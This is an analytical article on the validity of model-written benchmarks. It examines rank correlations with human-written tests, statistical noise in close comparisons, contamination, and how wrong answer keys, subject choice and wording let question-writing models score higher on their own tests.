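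This screen is fairer than one based on the full task, because a model that fails without the video may succeed with it. But with four answer options, at least two of four random guessers would be right on 26% of questions, so the screen probably removed many sound questions by chance.

Screening can also slightly penalise the models used for it. If their blind answers were random guesses, each would be right on only 14% of the surviving questions, compared with 25% for a model not used for screening. A screening model that couldn't make out the video on half of the questions, and repeated its blind guesses there, would score about five points less than an equally able model that wasn't used for screening.

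Such a gap would matter here, since the best model, Qwen3.6-27B, got 50.0% and people averaged 68.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash may have lost points because it screened the questions and gained some because it wrote them, and its final score combines the two effects. Tashkovska and colleagues could estimate the effect of screening by testing Gemini and some outside models, with the video, on the 1,801 questions they removed.

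## Do model-written questions rank models as human-written ones do?

A model's score depends on how hard the questions are, and screening can change their difficulty a great deal. Developers therefore usually validate a model-written benchmark by scoring the same models on it and on a human-written test, then checking whether both tests put the models in the same order.

### Two measures of agreement

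Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) ran this comparison on five models in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* They gave GPT-4 Turbo the passages from two human-written reading tests, DROP and CondaQA, and had it write new questions. DROP tests counting, comparison and arithmetic with facts from a passage, and CondaQA tests what follows from a negated statement. A new question counted only if one researcher judged it valid and at least two of three people gave the same answer. All scores are percentages.

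| Model | DROP, human-written | DROP, model-written | CondaQA, human-written | CondaQA, model-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 74.3 | 90.9 | 72.4 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o | 61.7 | 84.8 | 69.8 | 84.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 59.3 | 81.8 | 76.7 | 79.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 57.9 | 75.8 | 70.7 | 76.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.5 | 74.6 | 81.0 | 81.4 |

Pearson correlation compares the scores themselves. If x and y are a model's scores on the two tests, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all the models, then:

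r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

It equals 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line, even if every model scores higher on one test. Spearman correlation uses only the ranks. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, then, without ties:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

On DROP, the models rank in the same order on human-written and model-written questions, so the rank correlation ρ is 1. Pearson's r is 0.94 because the gaps between the models' scores differ. Qwen leads Llama by 7.4 points on the human-written questions but by only 1.2 on the model-written ones.

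On CondaQA, GPT-4o moves from last to first and Llama from first to third. The squared rank differences add up to 26, so Spearman's ρ = 1 − 156/120 = −0.3. Pearson's r is close to zero.

Gill and colleagues conclude that model-written tests can't yet reliably replace human-written ones, even for ranking. The CondaQA result is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because chance could explain much of the change in ranking. The reported percentages are consistent with a human-written set of 116 questions, which would give each score a standard error of about four points, and the five models' scores span only 11 points. The result does show that human approval of the questions doesn't guarantee a matching ranking, since reviewers judged 64.5% of GPT-4 Turbo's CondaQA questions valid, compared with 58.1% of the originals.

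### Eight models on a remade MMLU

The best-known positive result comes from *YourBench*, which used Wikipedia pages to remake seven MMLU subjects (astronomy, social science, virology, world religions, international law, nutrition and anatomy). It tested Llama and Qwen models from 2023 and 2024 on the old and new questions. The correlation between models' average scores on the two sets was 1.0 by Spearman's ρ and 0.96 by Pearson's r.

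The main text says eight models took the tests but the correlation of averages used seven data points, the same as the number of subjects. The appendix gives eight points and its table lists eight models, so the seven is almost certainly a mistake.

There is also a problem with the averages in that table. They put Qwen2.5 7B ahead of Qwen1 72B on the new questions (70.78 against 69.89) but behind it on the old ones (78.84 against 79.84), which is impossible if ρ is 1. Most of the printed averages don't match the subject scores next to them. The subject scores themselves give these averages for six of the models (all but Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B):

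| Model | Original MMLU | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1 72B | 80.28 | 69.59 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.63 | 69.35 |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.02 | 66.58 |
| Llama 2 70B | 72.41 | 66.19 |
| Qwen1 7B | 61.96 | 59.87 |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.03 | 42.85 |

The new questions rank the eight models in the same order as MMLU does. A random ordering had a 1 in 40,320 chance of matching, so the new questions measure something that MMLU also measures.

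But the match was also partly luck. On the new questions, the first two models in the table are 0.24 points apart, and Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 70B are 0.39 apart. Each average has a standard error of nearly one point. Even if the measured gaps were exactly right, a fresh set of questions would keep both pairs in the same order less than half the time.

*YourBench* also reports much weaker correlations (Pearson 0.38, Spearman 0.30) over the 56 combinations of model and subject. They are weak mostly because the difficulty of each subject changed. Qwen2.5 72B scored 91% on MMLU's social science questions and 52% on the new ones, while in virology it went from 56% to 65%. Pooling all 56 pairs mixes these shifts with differences between models. Within a subject, the rankings agree far better. The published scores give a ρ of 0.81 for astronomy, 0.88 for social science, 0.92 for virology and 0.93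 for world religions.

The same scores don't support the claim that the new questions are consistently harder, since most models did better on them in virology, nutrition and anatomy. In social science, seven of the eight models scored between 46% and 52%, though they had scored 80–92% on the original. Such low, similar scores from strong and weak models may mean that many of the questions had wrong answer keys or made no sense without the source page. If so, the models kept a similar ranking despite these flaws, so a high rank correlation is poor evidence that individual questions are sound.

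### Why close competitors are harder

The eight models' MMLU scores ranged from about 50% to more than 80%. Almost any test of knowledge would put Llama 2 7B last, but people who consult a leaderboard usually want to choose between models a point or two apart.

Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, give a formula for how far to trust such a gap. If two models score a and b on N questions, and a is higher:

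z = (a − b)√N / √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b))

The probability that the leader really is better is then roughly Φ(z), the share of a normal distribution below z. (The paper prints 1 − Φ(z), which would give the leader less than an even chance.) With 500 questions, scores of 70% and 50% give a z of 6.6, so the order is practically certain. Scores of 71% and 70% give a z of 0.35 and a probability of 64%. Raising that to 95% would take about 11,000 questions. The formula treats the models' results as independent, so it overstates the noise when both models fail the same questions, but confirming a one-point gap still takes a very large test.

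*STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for tables that contain text, derives the same conclusion. As two benchmarks of equal size grow, the expected disagreement between their rankings shrinks exponentially, at a rate that depends only on the pair of models hardest to tell apart.

*RehearsalBench* (2026) tests whether models can predict what happens when a company changes something, and compares its ranking of 12 models with a ranking based on real changes. The rank correlation is 0.92, and the same five models are the top five in both rankings. But one of Anthropic's Sonnet models is second on the benchmark and fifth on the real changes, where the fourth to eighth models have nearly equal scores. The high correlation is therefore little help to a buyer choosing among the top five.

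### Larger comparisons

Majurski and Matuszek tested 13 models on questions from 12 existing datasets, including HotpotQA and MuSiQue, and on model-written questions about the same passages. When they pooled the multiple-choice questions from five writers and averaged each model's scores over all the datasets, Spearman's ρ between scores on the existing and model-written questions was 0.91. Across individual model-dataset pairs, Pearson's r was 0.74. As with the remade MMLU, averaging over many subjects removes much of the disagreement.

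The agreement depended heavily on the writer. Llama 4 Maverick's questions gave a ρ of 0.92, while those written by the small Llama 3.2 3B gave only 0.25. GPT-4.1 is more capable than Llama 3.1 8B, but its questions gave a lower ρ (0.80 against 0.89). GPT-4.1-mini's test was far too easy but still had a ρ of 0.75.

With free-text answers, the pooled ρ fell from 0.91 to 0.61. Majurski and Matuszek say that none of their findings depend on the format, but the drop matters to anyone who plans to use the ranking.

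In a remake of six MMLU-Pro subjects, gpt-oss-120b wrote the questions from textbooks. Models' scores on the remake correlated with their scores on the original questions, with a ρ of 0.83 and an r of 0.78. Some disagreement was to be expected, because the textbooks didn't cover quite the same topics as the original questions.

Yuan and colleagues got higher correlations without any source documents. Their program, BenchMaker, has GPT-4o mini write questions from a short description of the desired test. The scores of 12 models on these questions had a Pearson correlation of 0.967 with their MMLU-Pro scores, and the average Spearman correlation over three benchmarks was 0.966.

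On the mathematics benchmark MATH, a plain prompt gave a Pearson correlation of only 0.69. Adding variety to the prompts raised it to 0.78, two checks on the answers raised it to 0.84, and steps that made the questions progressively harder raised it to 0.94. A developer who uses only a plain prompt therefore shouldn't expect as much agreement as a carefully built pipeline achieves.

### When the compared systems differ in kind

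van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025), in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, tested systems that look up passages and then answer in free text. They used two public datasets, SQuAD and ASQA, and two sets of real users' questions about products of the software company Pega. For each dataset, they compared about 100 human-written questions with 100 that GPT-4o had written.

Agreement was measured with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of models that both tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

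In the first experiment, the answering model stayed the same and only the retrieval settings changed. The system could use one passage, up to five, up to ten, or ten with no minimum similarity to the question. The average τ depended on how the researchers scored the answers:

| Measure | Average τ |
|---|---|
| BLEU (word overlap, penalises extra words) | 0.84 |
| ROUGE (word overlap, rewards coverage) | 0.67 |
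| Similarity in meaning to the reference answer | 0.67 |
| Context precision (whether the useful passages rank first) | 0.08 |

Context precision failed because one passage was usually enough to answer GPT-4o's questions. Most of the human-written sets required more than one, so the single-passage system did clearly worse on them.

In the second experiment, van Elburg and colleagues kept the settings the same and compared five answering models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and a 7-billion-parameter Llama. Agreement was now often low, and τ was negative for some combinations of dataset and measure. They give no average for this experiment.

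They suspect two causes. The first is that the tasks differ. ASQA's human-written questions are deliberately ambiguous, such as how many state parks Virginia has, which depends on the year. For the same dataset, GPT-4o generated a question about which award an actor won at a particular film festival. The second is style. GPT-4o wrote the reference answers, so they may favour models that write like it, whereas four retrieval settings with the same answering model all produce similar prose. Style in the reference answers can't be the whole explanation, because rankings also disagreed on measures that don't use a reference answer.

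Both experiments are small. Four settings form only six pairs, so one reversed pair lowers τ from 1 to 0.67. The retrieval settings were also easy to order, since more passages generally helped. Van Elburg and colleagues deliberately used a simple prompt and no filtering, and they ran no significance tests. Multiple-choice items would remove the need to match a reference answer's wording, but they wouldn't make GPT-4o's questions resemble those of real users.

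Even so, a company can trust a model-written test more when tuning one system than when choosing between models from different developers, which is the main purpose of public benchmarks.

### How good is the human standard?

Human-written benchmarks don't agree perfectly with each other either. In *Benchmark^2* (2026), the mathematics competition AIME 2024 has a τ of about 0.62–0.71 with other mathematics benchmarks. A τ of 0.62 means that two tests rank 81% of pairs of models in the same order, if there are no ties. The closest pair of general reasoning benchmarks, DROP and BBH, has a τ of 0.85. It would be unreasonable to expect a model-written test to agree with a human-written one more closely than a second human-written test on the same subject would.

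Two tests can also rank models similarly because both reflect general ability, not because they share content. Majurski and Matuszek's multiple-choice tests on prosthetic hands and on benchmark contamination produced rankings with a correlation of 0.91, the same as the headline figure for human-written and model-written questions about identical passages. Using the same pipeline for both tests may have increased the agreement, but two tests don't have to cover the same knowledge to reach a correlation of 0.91.

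General ability doesn't always predict how models rank on a specialised task, though. In *RehearsalBench*, the LMArena leaderboard ordered only 60% of model pairs as the real changes did. A high correlation on such a task is therefore more informative than one on general knowledge.

If some models trained on the human-written questions (contamination), their scores on that benchmark are too high, and a fresh test should disagree with it. *SHELF* (Bommarito, 2026) cites GSM1k, a new set of school maths problems built to match an older set, on which models' accuracy dropped by up to eight points. Suppose model A's true score is 70% and model B's is 72%, but A has memorised enough old questions to score 78% on the old benchmark. A fresh test that correctly ranks B first will lower the rank correlation. The correlation alone can't show which test is wrong, so a developer needs other evidence,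 such as whether A can reproduce the old questions.

The human-written questions used as the standard may also be partly written by models. Majurski and Matuszek had Llama 4 Maverick reword most of them so that they made sense without the passage, and the multiple-choice versions needed new distractors. Maverick also wrote the multiple-choice questions that agreed best with that standard. Rewording by two other models gave nearly the same results, which makes a large effect from the choice of rewording model less likely. MMLU-Pro, the standard in two of these comparisons, includes distractors written by GPT-4 Turbo.

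Even if the human-written questions were flawless, rank correlation would be a poor way to detect favouritism. Suppose the model that writes the questions would score 70% on neutral questions, and its nearest rivals 60% and 80%. A five-point bonus on its own questions would leave it in second place, with a rank correlation of 1. If a rival's score were 71%, the same bonus would put the writer ahead of it. The formula from Yuan and colleagues doesn't account for this bonus, because it assumes that both models do equally well on faulty items. That assumption would fail if the writer made the same mistakes when answering questions as when writing them.

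## Why would a model score higher on questions it wrote?

If a model makes the same mistake when writing a question's answer key and when answering the question, its wrong answer is marked correct. It may also choose subjects on which it is more accurate, or phrase questions in a way that is easier for it to process. *SILENCER* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured all three effects. The team wrote most of its test questions with BenchMaker, which it had also built.

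### Measuring self-bias

A high score on its own questions doesn't show that a model has an advantage, because the questions may be easy for everyone. Yuan and colleagues therefore compare the model with a group of reference models on the same test:

relative performance = the model's score / the reference models' average score

They then subtract the model's relative performance on a human-written test of the same subject:

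self-bias = relative performance on its own questions − relative performance on human-written questions

Suppose a model scores 77% on its own questions, where the reference models average 70%, and 52% on human-written questions, where they average 50%. Its relative performance is 1.10 on its own questions and 1.04 on the human-written ones, so its self-bias is 0.06. Without self-bias, it would have scored about 73% (1.04 × 70) on its own questions. Self-bias therefore accounts for about four points of the 25-point gap between its two scores, and the rest comes from its own questions being easier.

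Seven models from 2024 and early 2025 each wrote a mathematics test and a language understanding test. All seven took every test and also served as the reference group. The human-written standards were MATH and MMLU-Pro.

| Writer | Self-bias, mathematics | Self-bias, language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.14 | 0.027 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.092 | 0.12 |
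| Qwen-Plus | 0.058 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o | 0.057 | 0.013 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.008 | −0.006 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-32B | −0.021 | 0.006 |
| **Average** | **0.103** | **0.058** |

On a test where the reference models average 70%, these averages correspond to about seven points in mathematics and four in language understanding. The mathematics figure depends heavily on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The other six models average 0.056.

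Contamination distorts the individual rows. A statistical test suggested that QwQ, the DeepSeek model, GPT-4o and Gemini had trained on MMLU-Pro questions, and that the first two had also trained on MATH questions. In each column, the models flagged by the test have the lowest self-bias. Leaked questions raise a model's score on the human-written test, which makes its self-bias look smaller, but they also raise the reference average, which makes the other models' self-bias look larger. These distortions cancel in the overall averages because the seven models are their own reference group, so their relative performance on the human-written test always averages exactly 1.

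### Separating the three causes

To isolate each cause, Yuan and colleagues started from a human-written test, replaced one ingredient with the model's own version, and measured how much the model's relative performance rose.

| Cause | Questions | Wording | Keys | Effect, mathematics | Effect, language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong keys | Human-written | Original | The model's | 0.092 | 0.055 |
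| Subject matter | The model's | Reworded by a stand-in for people | From the same stand-in | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Wording | Human-written | Reworded by the model | Original | 0.021 | 0.006 |

OpenAI's o3-mini reworded and answered the questions, because there were too many to make hiring people practical. Using a model instead of people makes the subject-matter row less certain. For example, if o3-mini shares some of GPT-4o's mistakes, some of GPT-4o's wrong answer keys would have remained and made the effect of subject matter look larger.

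Wrong keys account for about 67% of the sum of the three effects in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. That sum is larger than the self-bias it is meant to explain (0.137 against 0.103 in mathematics, and 0.068 against 0.058 in language understanding), so the effects must overlap. One likely reason is that the wrong-key experiment made each model answer questions it hadn't chosen. A model that picks its own subjects may avoid the ones where it makes mistakes, and would then write fewer wrong keys.

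Another result from the same work suggests caution about the exact shares. When Yuan and colleagues tried to remove each cause separately, having other models reword the questions reduced self-bias in mathematics slightly more (from 0.121 to 0.107) than correcting the keys did (to 0.111). But the correction step left most wrong keys in place, so this doesn't overturn the finding that wrong keys matter most.

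All these questions came from short task descriptions, with no source documents. A writer model's mistakes are most likely to end up in the answer key when, as here, the model has to supply every fact and work out every answer itself.

### How a wrong key moves the ranking

A benchmark score is the share of questions on which a model's answer matches the key, whether or not the key is right. In the mathematics tests, o3-mini judged an average of 88% of the keys correct, ranging from 82% for Qwen-Plus to 93% for QwQ. If 88% of a test's keys are correct, a model that answers every question correctly would score 88%, while the model that wrote the test would score 100% if it repeated all its errors and answered everything else correctly.

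Most writers will repeat only some of their errors. If c is the share of items with correct keys, a is a model's accuracy on those items, and m is the share of wrongly keyed items on which it picks the wrong key, then:

published score = c × a + (1 − c) × m

If t is the share of wrongly keyed items that the model answers correctly, its true accuracy is:

true accuracy = c × a + (1 − c) × t

Subtracting one from the other shows how far the wrong keys move its score:

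published score − true accuracy = (1 − c) × (m − t)

On questions with wrong answer keys, a model gains if it repeats the writer's errors more often than it finds the right answer, and loses if it finds the right answer more often. The example below uses 1,000 questions, 120 of them with wrong keys, and invented percentages.

| | Writer | Stronger rival | Weaker rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the 880 items with correct keys | 95% | 97.5% | 60% |
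| Picks the wrong key on the other 120 | 60% | 5% | 30% |
| Gives the right answer on the other 120 | 30% | 90% | 40% |
| True accuracy on all 1,000 | 87.2% | 96.6% | 57.6% |
| Published score | 90.8% | 86.4% | 56.4% |

The stronger rival's true accuracy is more than nine points higher than the writer's, but its benchmark score is more than four points lower. It loses ten points because it usually gives the right answer where the answer key is wrong. The weaker rival loses only about one point because it would have missed many of those questions even with a correct key. A perfect model would score 88%, which is still lower than the writer's score.

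Any better model can lose points this way if it doesn't share the writer's mistakes, and a model from a different family is less likely to share them. The size of the loss depends on how many keys are wrong. The hand checks of document-based questions described earlier found error rates of 1.5% for the tests written from textbook chapters and 7.5% for gpt-oss-120b's questions. At those rates, wrong keys could raise the writer's score by at most 1.5 or 7.5 points and lower an equally able model's score by the same amount, for a gap of up to 3 or 15 points.

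The textbook tests may contain an example. The experts found three wrong answer keys, all in the machine learning questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote those questions and scored up to 100% on them. If the wrong keys were still in place when Gemini took the test, it could only have scored 100% by giving the same wrong answers.

### Do models repeat their own mistakes?

The number of wrong keys alone doesn't determine self-bias. Qwen-Plus wrote slightly more wrong keys than Claude 3.5 Haiku in mathematics (18% against 17%), but its self-bias was about a seventh as large. The difference may depend on how reliably each model repeats its errors and how many of those errors other models share.

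Models repeat some errors consistently. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent if a model gives an equivalent wrong answer in its most likely response and in 15 further responses drawn with some randomness. If a writer makes such an error in an answer key, it will probably make the same error when it takes the test, and its answer will match the key. An error that appears in only a few responses is less likely to recur, so it raises the writer's score less.

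Yuan and colleagues also prove that, on average, models match answer keys they wrote at least as often as keys from models picked at random from the same group. Suppose model A answers a question with "10" on 80% of attempts and "12" on 20%, and model B does the reverse. If each model writes a key and then answers independently, it matches its own key 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²) and the other model's key 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). These figures are the same whether the true answer is 10 or 12.

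The proof covers the average over a group, so individual models can be exceptions. A model that answers "10" on 60% of attempts and "12" on the rest matches its own key 52% of the time. If another model always answers "10", the first model matches that model's key 60% of the time. A model therefore benefits more from writing the key when its answers are consistent.

### Strong models and human mistakes

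Human experts also write wrong answer keys, and strong models lose points as a result. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from theoretical physicists. They first marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong, but when they went back to the experts, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. In each of these cases Astra's answer agreed with the corrected solution, and its final score was 49 of 50.

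If nobody had noticed the experts' mistakes, Astra would have lost those points, but another model would have gained them only by making the same mistakes. A model that had written the solutions and made those mistakes itself could have matched its own wrong answer keys and scored higher than Astra.

Checking the questions that a strong model gets "wrong" can uncover incorrect answer keys. But if that model also wrote the questions, the check will miss the incorrect keys that match its own answers, which are the ones that inflate its score.

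*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows how much flawed questions can change a comparison. Physicists reviewed all 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, an expert-written test of condensed matter theory. They repaired 29 by correcting the reference answer or adding a missing assumption, and removed one. The grading procedure stayed the same, and each score is an average over four attempts per question.

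| Model | Original questions | After repair | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 61.0% | 87.2% | 26.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53.5% | 85.2% | 31.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 61.5% | 84.2% | 22.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.5% | 78.1% | 27.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 45.0% | 60.7% | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27.5% | 54.6% | 27.1 |

After the repairs, Claude Fable 5 went from eight points behind Kimi K3 to one point ahead. With only 50 questions, some of that movement could be chance. Qwen gained more than GPT-5.6-Sol, so the strongest models didn't always gain the most. Some of the repaired questions had unclear wording rather than a wrong answer key, and clearer wording can help a weak model as much as a strong one.

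On the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, the gains did follow the models' strength, from 14.5 points for Qwen to 31.4 for GPT-5.6-Sol. But Ansari and colleagues reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt in a separate run, then dropped the flawed ones. This selection favours GPT-5.6-Sol, just as keeping only the questions a model fails puts it at a disadvantage.

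### When the bias is in the text

Translation tests without an answer key can show whether a model has an advantage on texts it wrote that doesn't come from wrong keys. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write 200 texts in each of Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo. All three models then translated every text into English. The writer could gain only from the texts themselves or from the grading.

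The measure of bias is a model's average rank on its own test minus its average rank on the other two models' tests. Rank 1 is best, so a negative number means the model does better on its own test. When the writers also judged the translations, Claude's average rank was 1.12 on its own test, 1.56 on Gemini's and 1.78 on GPT's, so its bias was 1.12 − 1.67 = −0.55.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
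|---|---|---|---|
| Writer supplies only the texts, independent scoring | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Writer also judges the translations | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

In the first row, separate translation-scoring software graded the results, so the bias comes from the texts alone. The bias was larger for all three models when the writer was also the judge, partly because judges tend to prefer their own output. Every model also ranked itself first in that case. The first row is the closer comparison for multiple-choice questions, because they need no judge.

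The measure probably exaggerates the bias, because the other two models' tests also favour the models that wrote them. Suppose three equally good models each rank first on their own test, where the other two tie with an average rank of 2.5. Without bias, each model would have an average rank of 2, so each moves up one place on its own test. The measure gives −1.5 because it also counts the half-place that each model loses on the other models' tests.

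Xu and colleagues examined whether the advantage came from how the texts were written. In the main experiment, each model wrote a text and a reference translation together. These texts were easier to translate well than texts written without a reference, which suggests that the models avoided material they couldn't translate. The size of the effect varied widely. For Bemba, the average error score fell from 8.5 to 2.7 with Gemini but only from 4.1 to 3.9 with Claude.

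Removing the references didn't eliminate the bias. For Bemba, when each writer also served as judge, the three models' average bias was −0.51 without references and −0.47 with them.

Repetitive writing seems to be part of the explanation. Each model's texts resembled its own texts on other topics more than the other models' texts, even though the prompt asked for variety. Xu and colleagues classed 22% of Gemini's texts and 6% of GPT's as degenerate because they were so repetitive. They found that a model translated its own degenerate texts better than the other models did.

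The paper then compares the 50 most repetitive texts from each model with the 50 most varied, using the independent scoring software. With the varied texts, the bias shrank from −0.24 to −0.17 for Gemini, from −0.30 to −0.20 for GPT, and from −0.21 to slightly above zero for Claude. The paper describes Claude's improvement as the most modest of the three, but its figures show the largest change. This is better evidence than a correlation, though varied texts may also differ from repetitive ones in subject or difficulty.

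The bias was much weaker when the models wrote the questions in English and translated them into Bemba or Aymara, never exceeding 0.15 in either direction. Xu and colleagues think this is because all three models write varied English, but each repeats its own narrow set of phrases in a language it is less proficient in.

A second experiment, with open-ended chatbot prompts that the writers also judged, only partly supports this. Gemini's bias was −0.02 in English and −0.39 in Bemba, and Claude's was about zero in English and −0.18 in Bemba. But GPT-4.1's was close to −0.21 in English, Korean and Bemba, which proficiency in the language can't explain. Questions written in English probably have less bias from wording than the translation results suggest, but they may still have some.

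### Would source documents help?

Writing questions from documents should weaken the wrong-key effect the most, though this is an inference, because neither Yuan and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues tested such questions. A writer that takes its answer from a passage has less need to rely on memory, so it should record fewer errors from memory as answer keys. If it misreads the passage, it may not repeat the mistake when tested, because models are often tested without the document. If the test supplies the passage, though, the writer could misread it the same way twice.

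The protection is probably weaker for multi-hop questions. A document can supply each fact, but the writer still has to combine them, and if it makes a reasoning error in doing so, it may repeat that error when it answers the question. The three wrong answer keys in the textbook tests were errors of this kind.

Giving the writer source documents should only partly reduce the effect of subject matter. The documents limit what the writer can ask about, but the writer still chooses which facts to use and may choose ones it already knows. Documents do little to reduce the effect of wording, and nothing to reduce the effect of distractors that the writer invents.

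A developer can restrict the writer further. In SOMA, the benchmark of body movements in video, Gemini 2.5 Flash filled in fixed question templates, and rules generated both the correct answers and the distractors from existing descriptions of the videos. Tashkovska and colleagues argue that this leaves little room for bias in Gemini's favour. The argument is reasonable, but they didn't measure the remaining bias.

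One benchmark suggests that basing questions on sourced facts isn't enough to stop models from scoring higher on questions written by their own family. In *OenoBench* (Khudov, 2026), software extracted facts about wine from official registries, journals and reference sites. Five models wrote about 88% of the multiple-choice questions from these facts, and fixed templates produced the rest. Anthropic's models scored 9–10 points higher on questions written by Claude than on all other questions. OpenAI's models showed no clear difference, and Google's scored 6–10 points lower on Gemini's questions.

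These figures are raw differences in accuracy, so they reflect both bias and question difficulty. Gemini's questions were harder for every model, which explains Google's negative result. Claude's questions were easier only for Anthropic's models, so difficulty doesn't explain that gap. Khudov attributes the gap to a trace of Claude's style in the wording.

Wrong answer keys could still have contributed. Khudov reviewed the 97 questions that all 16 tested configurations had missed, and removed 54 as defective. But if the model that wrote a wrong key gave the same wrong answer when tested, the question counted as solved and was not included in that review.

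## What happens to scores when a different model writes the questions?

Wrong answer keys, familiar subjects and familiar wording could each help a model score higher on questions it wrote. To see whether they change a comparison between models, researchers can run a swap experiment, in which two or more models each write a test from the same brief and every tested model takes every test.

A swap experiment is easy to misread. Suppose models A and B each write a test and take both:

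| | Items written by A | Items written by B |
|---|---|---|
| Model A's score | 80% | 60% |
| Model B's score | 70% | 50% |

Models A and B both score 20 points higher on questions written by A than on questions written by B, and A leads B by ten points on both sets. B's questions are therefore harder, and neither model has an advantage on the questions it wrote, although A's scores alone would look like self-bias.

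The figure that would show bias is the interaction, which is the difference between the two models' differences:

interaction = (A on A's items − A on B's items) − (B on A's items − B on B's items)

In this example, the interaction is (80 − 60) − (70 − 50) = 0. If B had scored 60% on its own items instead of 50%, the interaction would be (80 − 60) − (70 − 60) = 10 points. Those 10 points are the sum of the two models' bonuses on their own items. Each model could have a bonus of five points, or one could have all ten.

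Scores from other models can separate the two bonuses. Suppose a group of unrelated models averages 65% on A's items and 50% on B's. Model A beats the group by 15 points on its own items and by ten on B's, so its bonus is five points. Model B scores 60% on its own items, which beats the group by ten points, and it beats the group by five on A's, so its bonus is also five points. The self-bias measure of Yuan and colleagues uses the same idea, but with a human-written test instead of another model's.

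Percentages can still mislead near the top of the scale. Suppose an easier test multiplies every model's odds of a right answer by about five. A model that scored 50% on the harder test scores 84% on the easier one, and a model that scored 90% scores 98%. The weaker model gains 34 points and the stronger one eight, although neither had a bonus. Comparing odds instead of percentages avoids this problem.

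### One tested model, three writers

*Beyond Reactivity* (Pasternak, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can spot a problem nobody has asked them about. The tested model receives a simulated office worker's emails, calendar entries and documents. A few of these contain evidence of a problem, such as an unanswered IT request that is holding up a report. The model has to find this evidence, describe the problem and choose the action that resolves it from about 25 options.

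In a side experiment, GPT-5-mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote 53 of these cases, and GPT-5 attempted all of them. The F1 score in the table is 1 when GPT-5 picks out exactly the right documents.

| Writer | Finding the documents (F1) | Solving the whole case |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.951 | 30.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.882 | 51.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.564 | 26.4% |

Pasternak and colleagues conclude that a single writer can leave patterns that models from its own family exploit. The drop in F1 on the cases Claude wrote is large, but it comes from only one row of a swap table. No Claude model was tested on the three sets, so Claude's cases may be harder for all models. For example, Claude might write irrelevant documents that look more like evidence.

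The family explanation also fits the last column poorly. GPT-5's success rate differs by almost 22 points between questions written by the two GPT models, but by less than four points between those written by GPT-5-mini and Claude, which is about two of each writer's 53 cases.

GPT-4.1 was the main writer of the full benchmark's 1,000 cases. It scored 0.46 on finding documents, behind GPT-5 (0.65), Claude Opus 4.1 (0.51) and Claude Sonnet 4 (0.47). Its fourth place doesn't rule out an advantage from writing the cases, since it might have scored even lower on another model's cases.

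### When both writers take both tests

In *RankJudge*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a much clearer effect, although their benchmark ranks models as judges rather than as question answerers. A judge reads two conversations between a user and an assistant about the same reference document. One conversation contains a single planted flaw, such as a later turn that contradicts an earlier one. To score, the judge must identify the better conversation, the turn with the flaw and which of seven types of flaw it is.

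GPT-5.5 wrote and checked the conversations for the main test. Tang and colleagues then had Claude Opus 4.7 write a smaller set and kept the rest of the method the same. The same 21 judges took both tests.

| Judge | Rank when GPT-5.5 writes | Rank when Opus 4.7 writes |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11 | 3 |

Each writer ranks higher on its own test than on the other's. A difference in difficulty between the tests can't easily explain this, because each rank compares judges on the same conversations.

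Chance could explain part of the change in rankings. The main ranking uses 652 pairs of conversations and the second only 107. The judges in third to ninth place on the main test are also within 93 points of each other on an Elo scale, where a judge rated 400 points above a pair's difficulty has ten-to-one odds of getting it right. If the other judges' ratings had stayed the same, GPT-5.5 would have had to lose at least 170 points to come seventh, and Opus would have had to gain at least 200 to come third. Scaling up the published margins of error to allow for the smaller set suggests that chance could move GPT-5.5 by about 170 points and Opus by about 115. Chance might therefore explain GPT-5.5's fall, but it is unlikely to explain all of Opus's rise.

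The main test set was also cleaned more than the Opus set. Tang and colleagues read 120 pairs from the main test, removed 17 that were ambiguous or mislabelled, and then dropped the hardest 5% of the rest. They did neither for the Opus set. A writer probably gains most on pairs with doubtful labels, because it is likely to read them as it did when it wrote them. Some of the bonus for Opus may come from these pairs.

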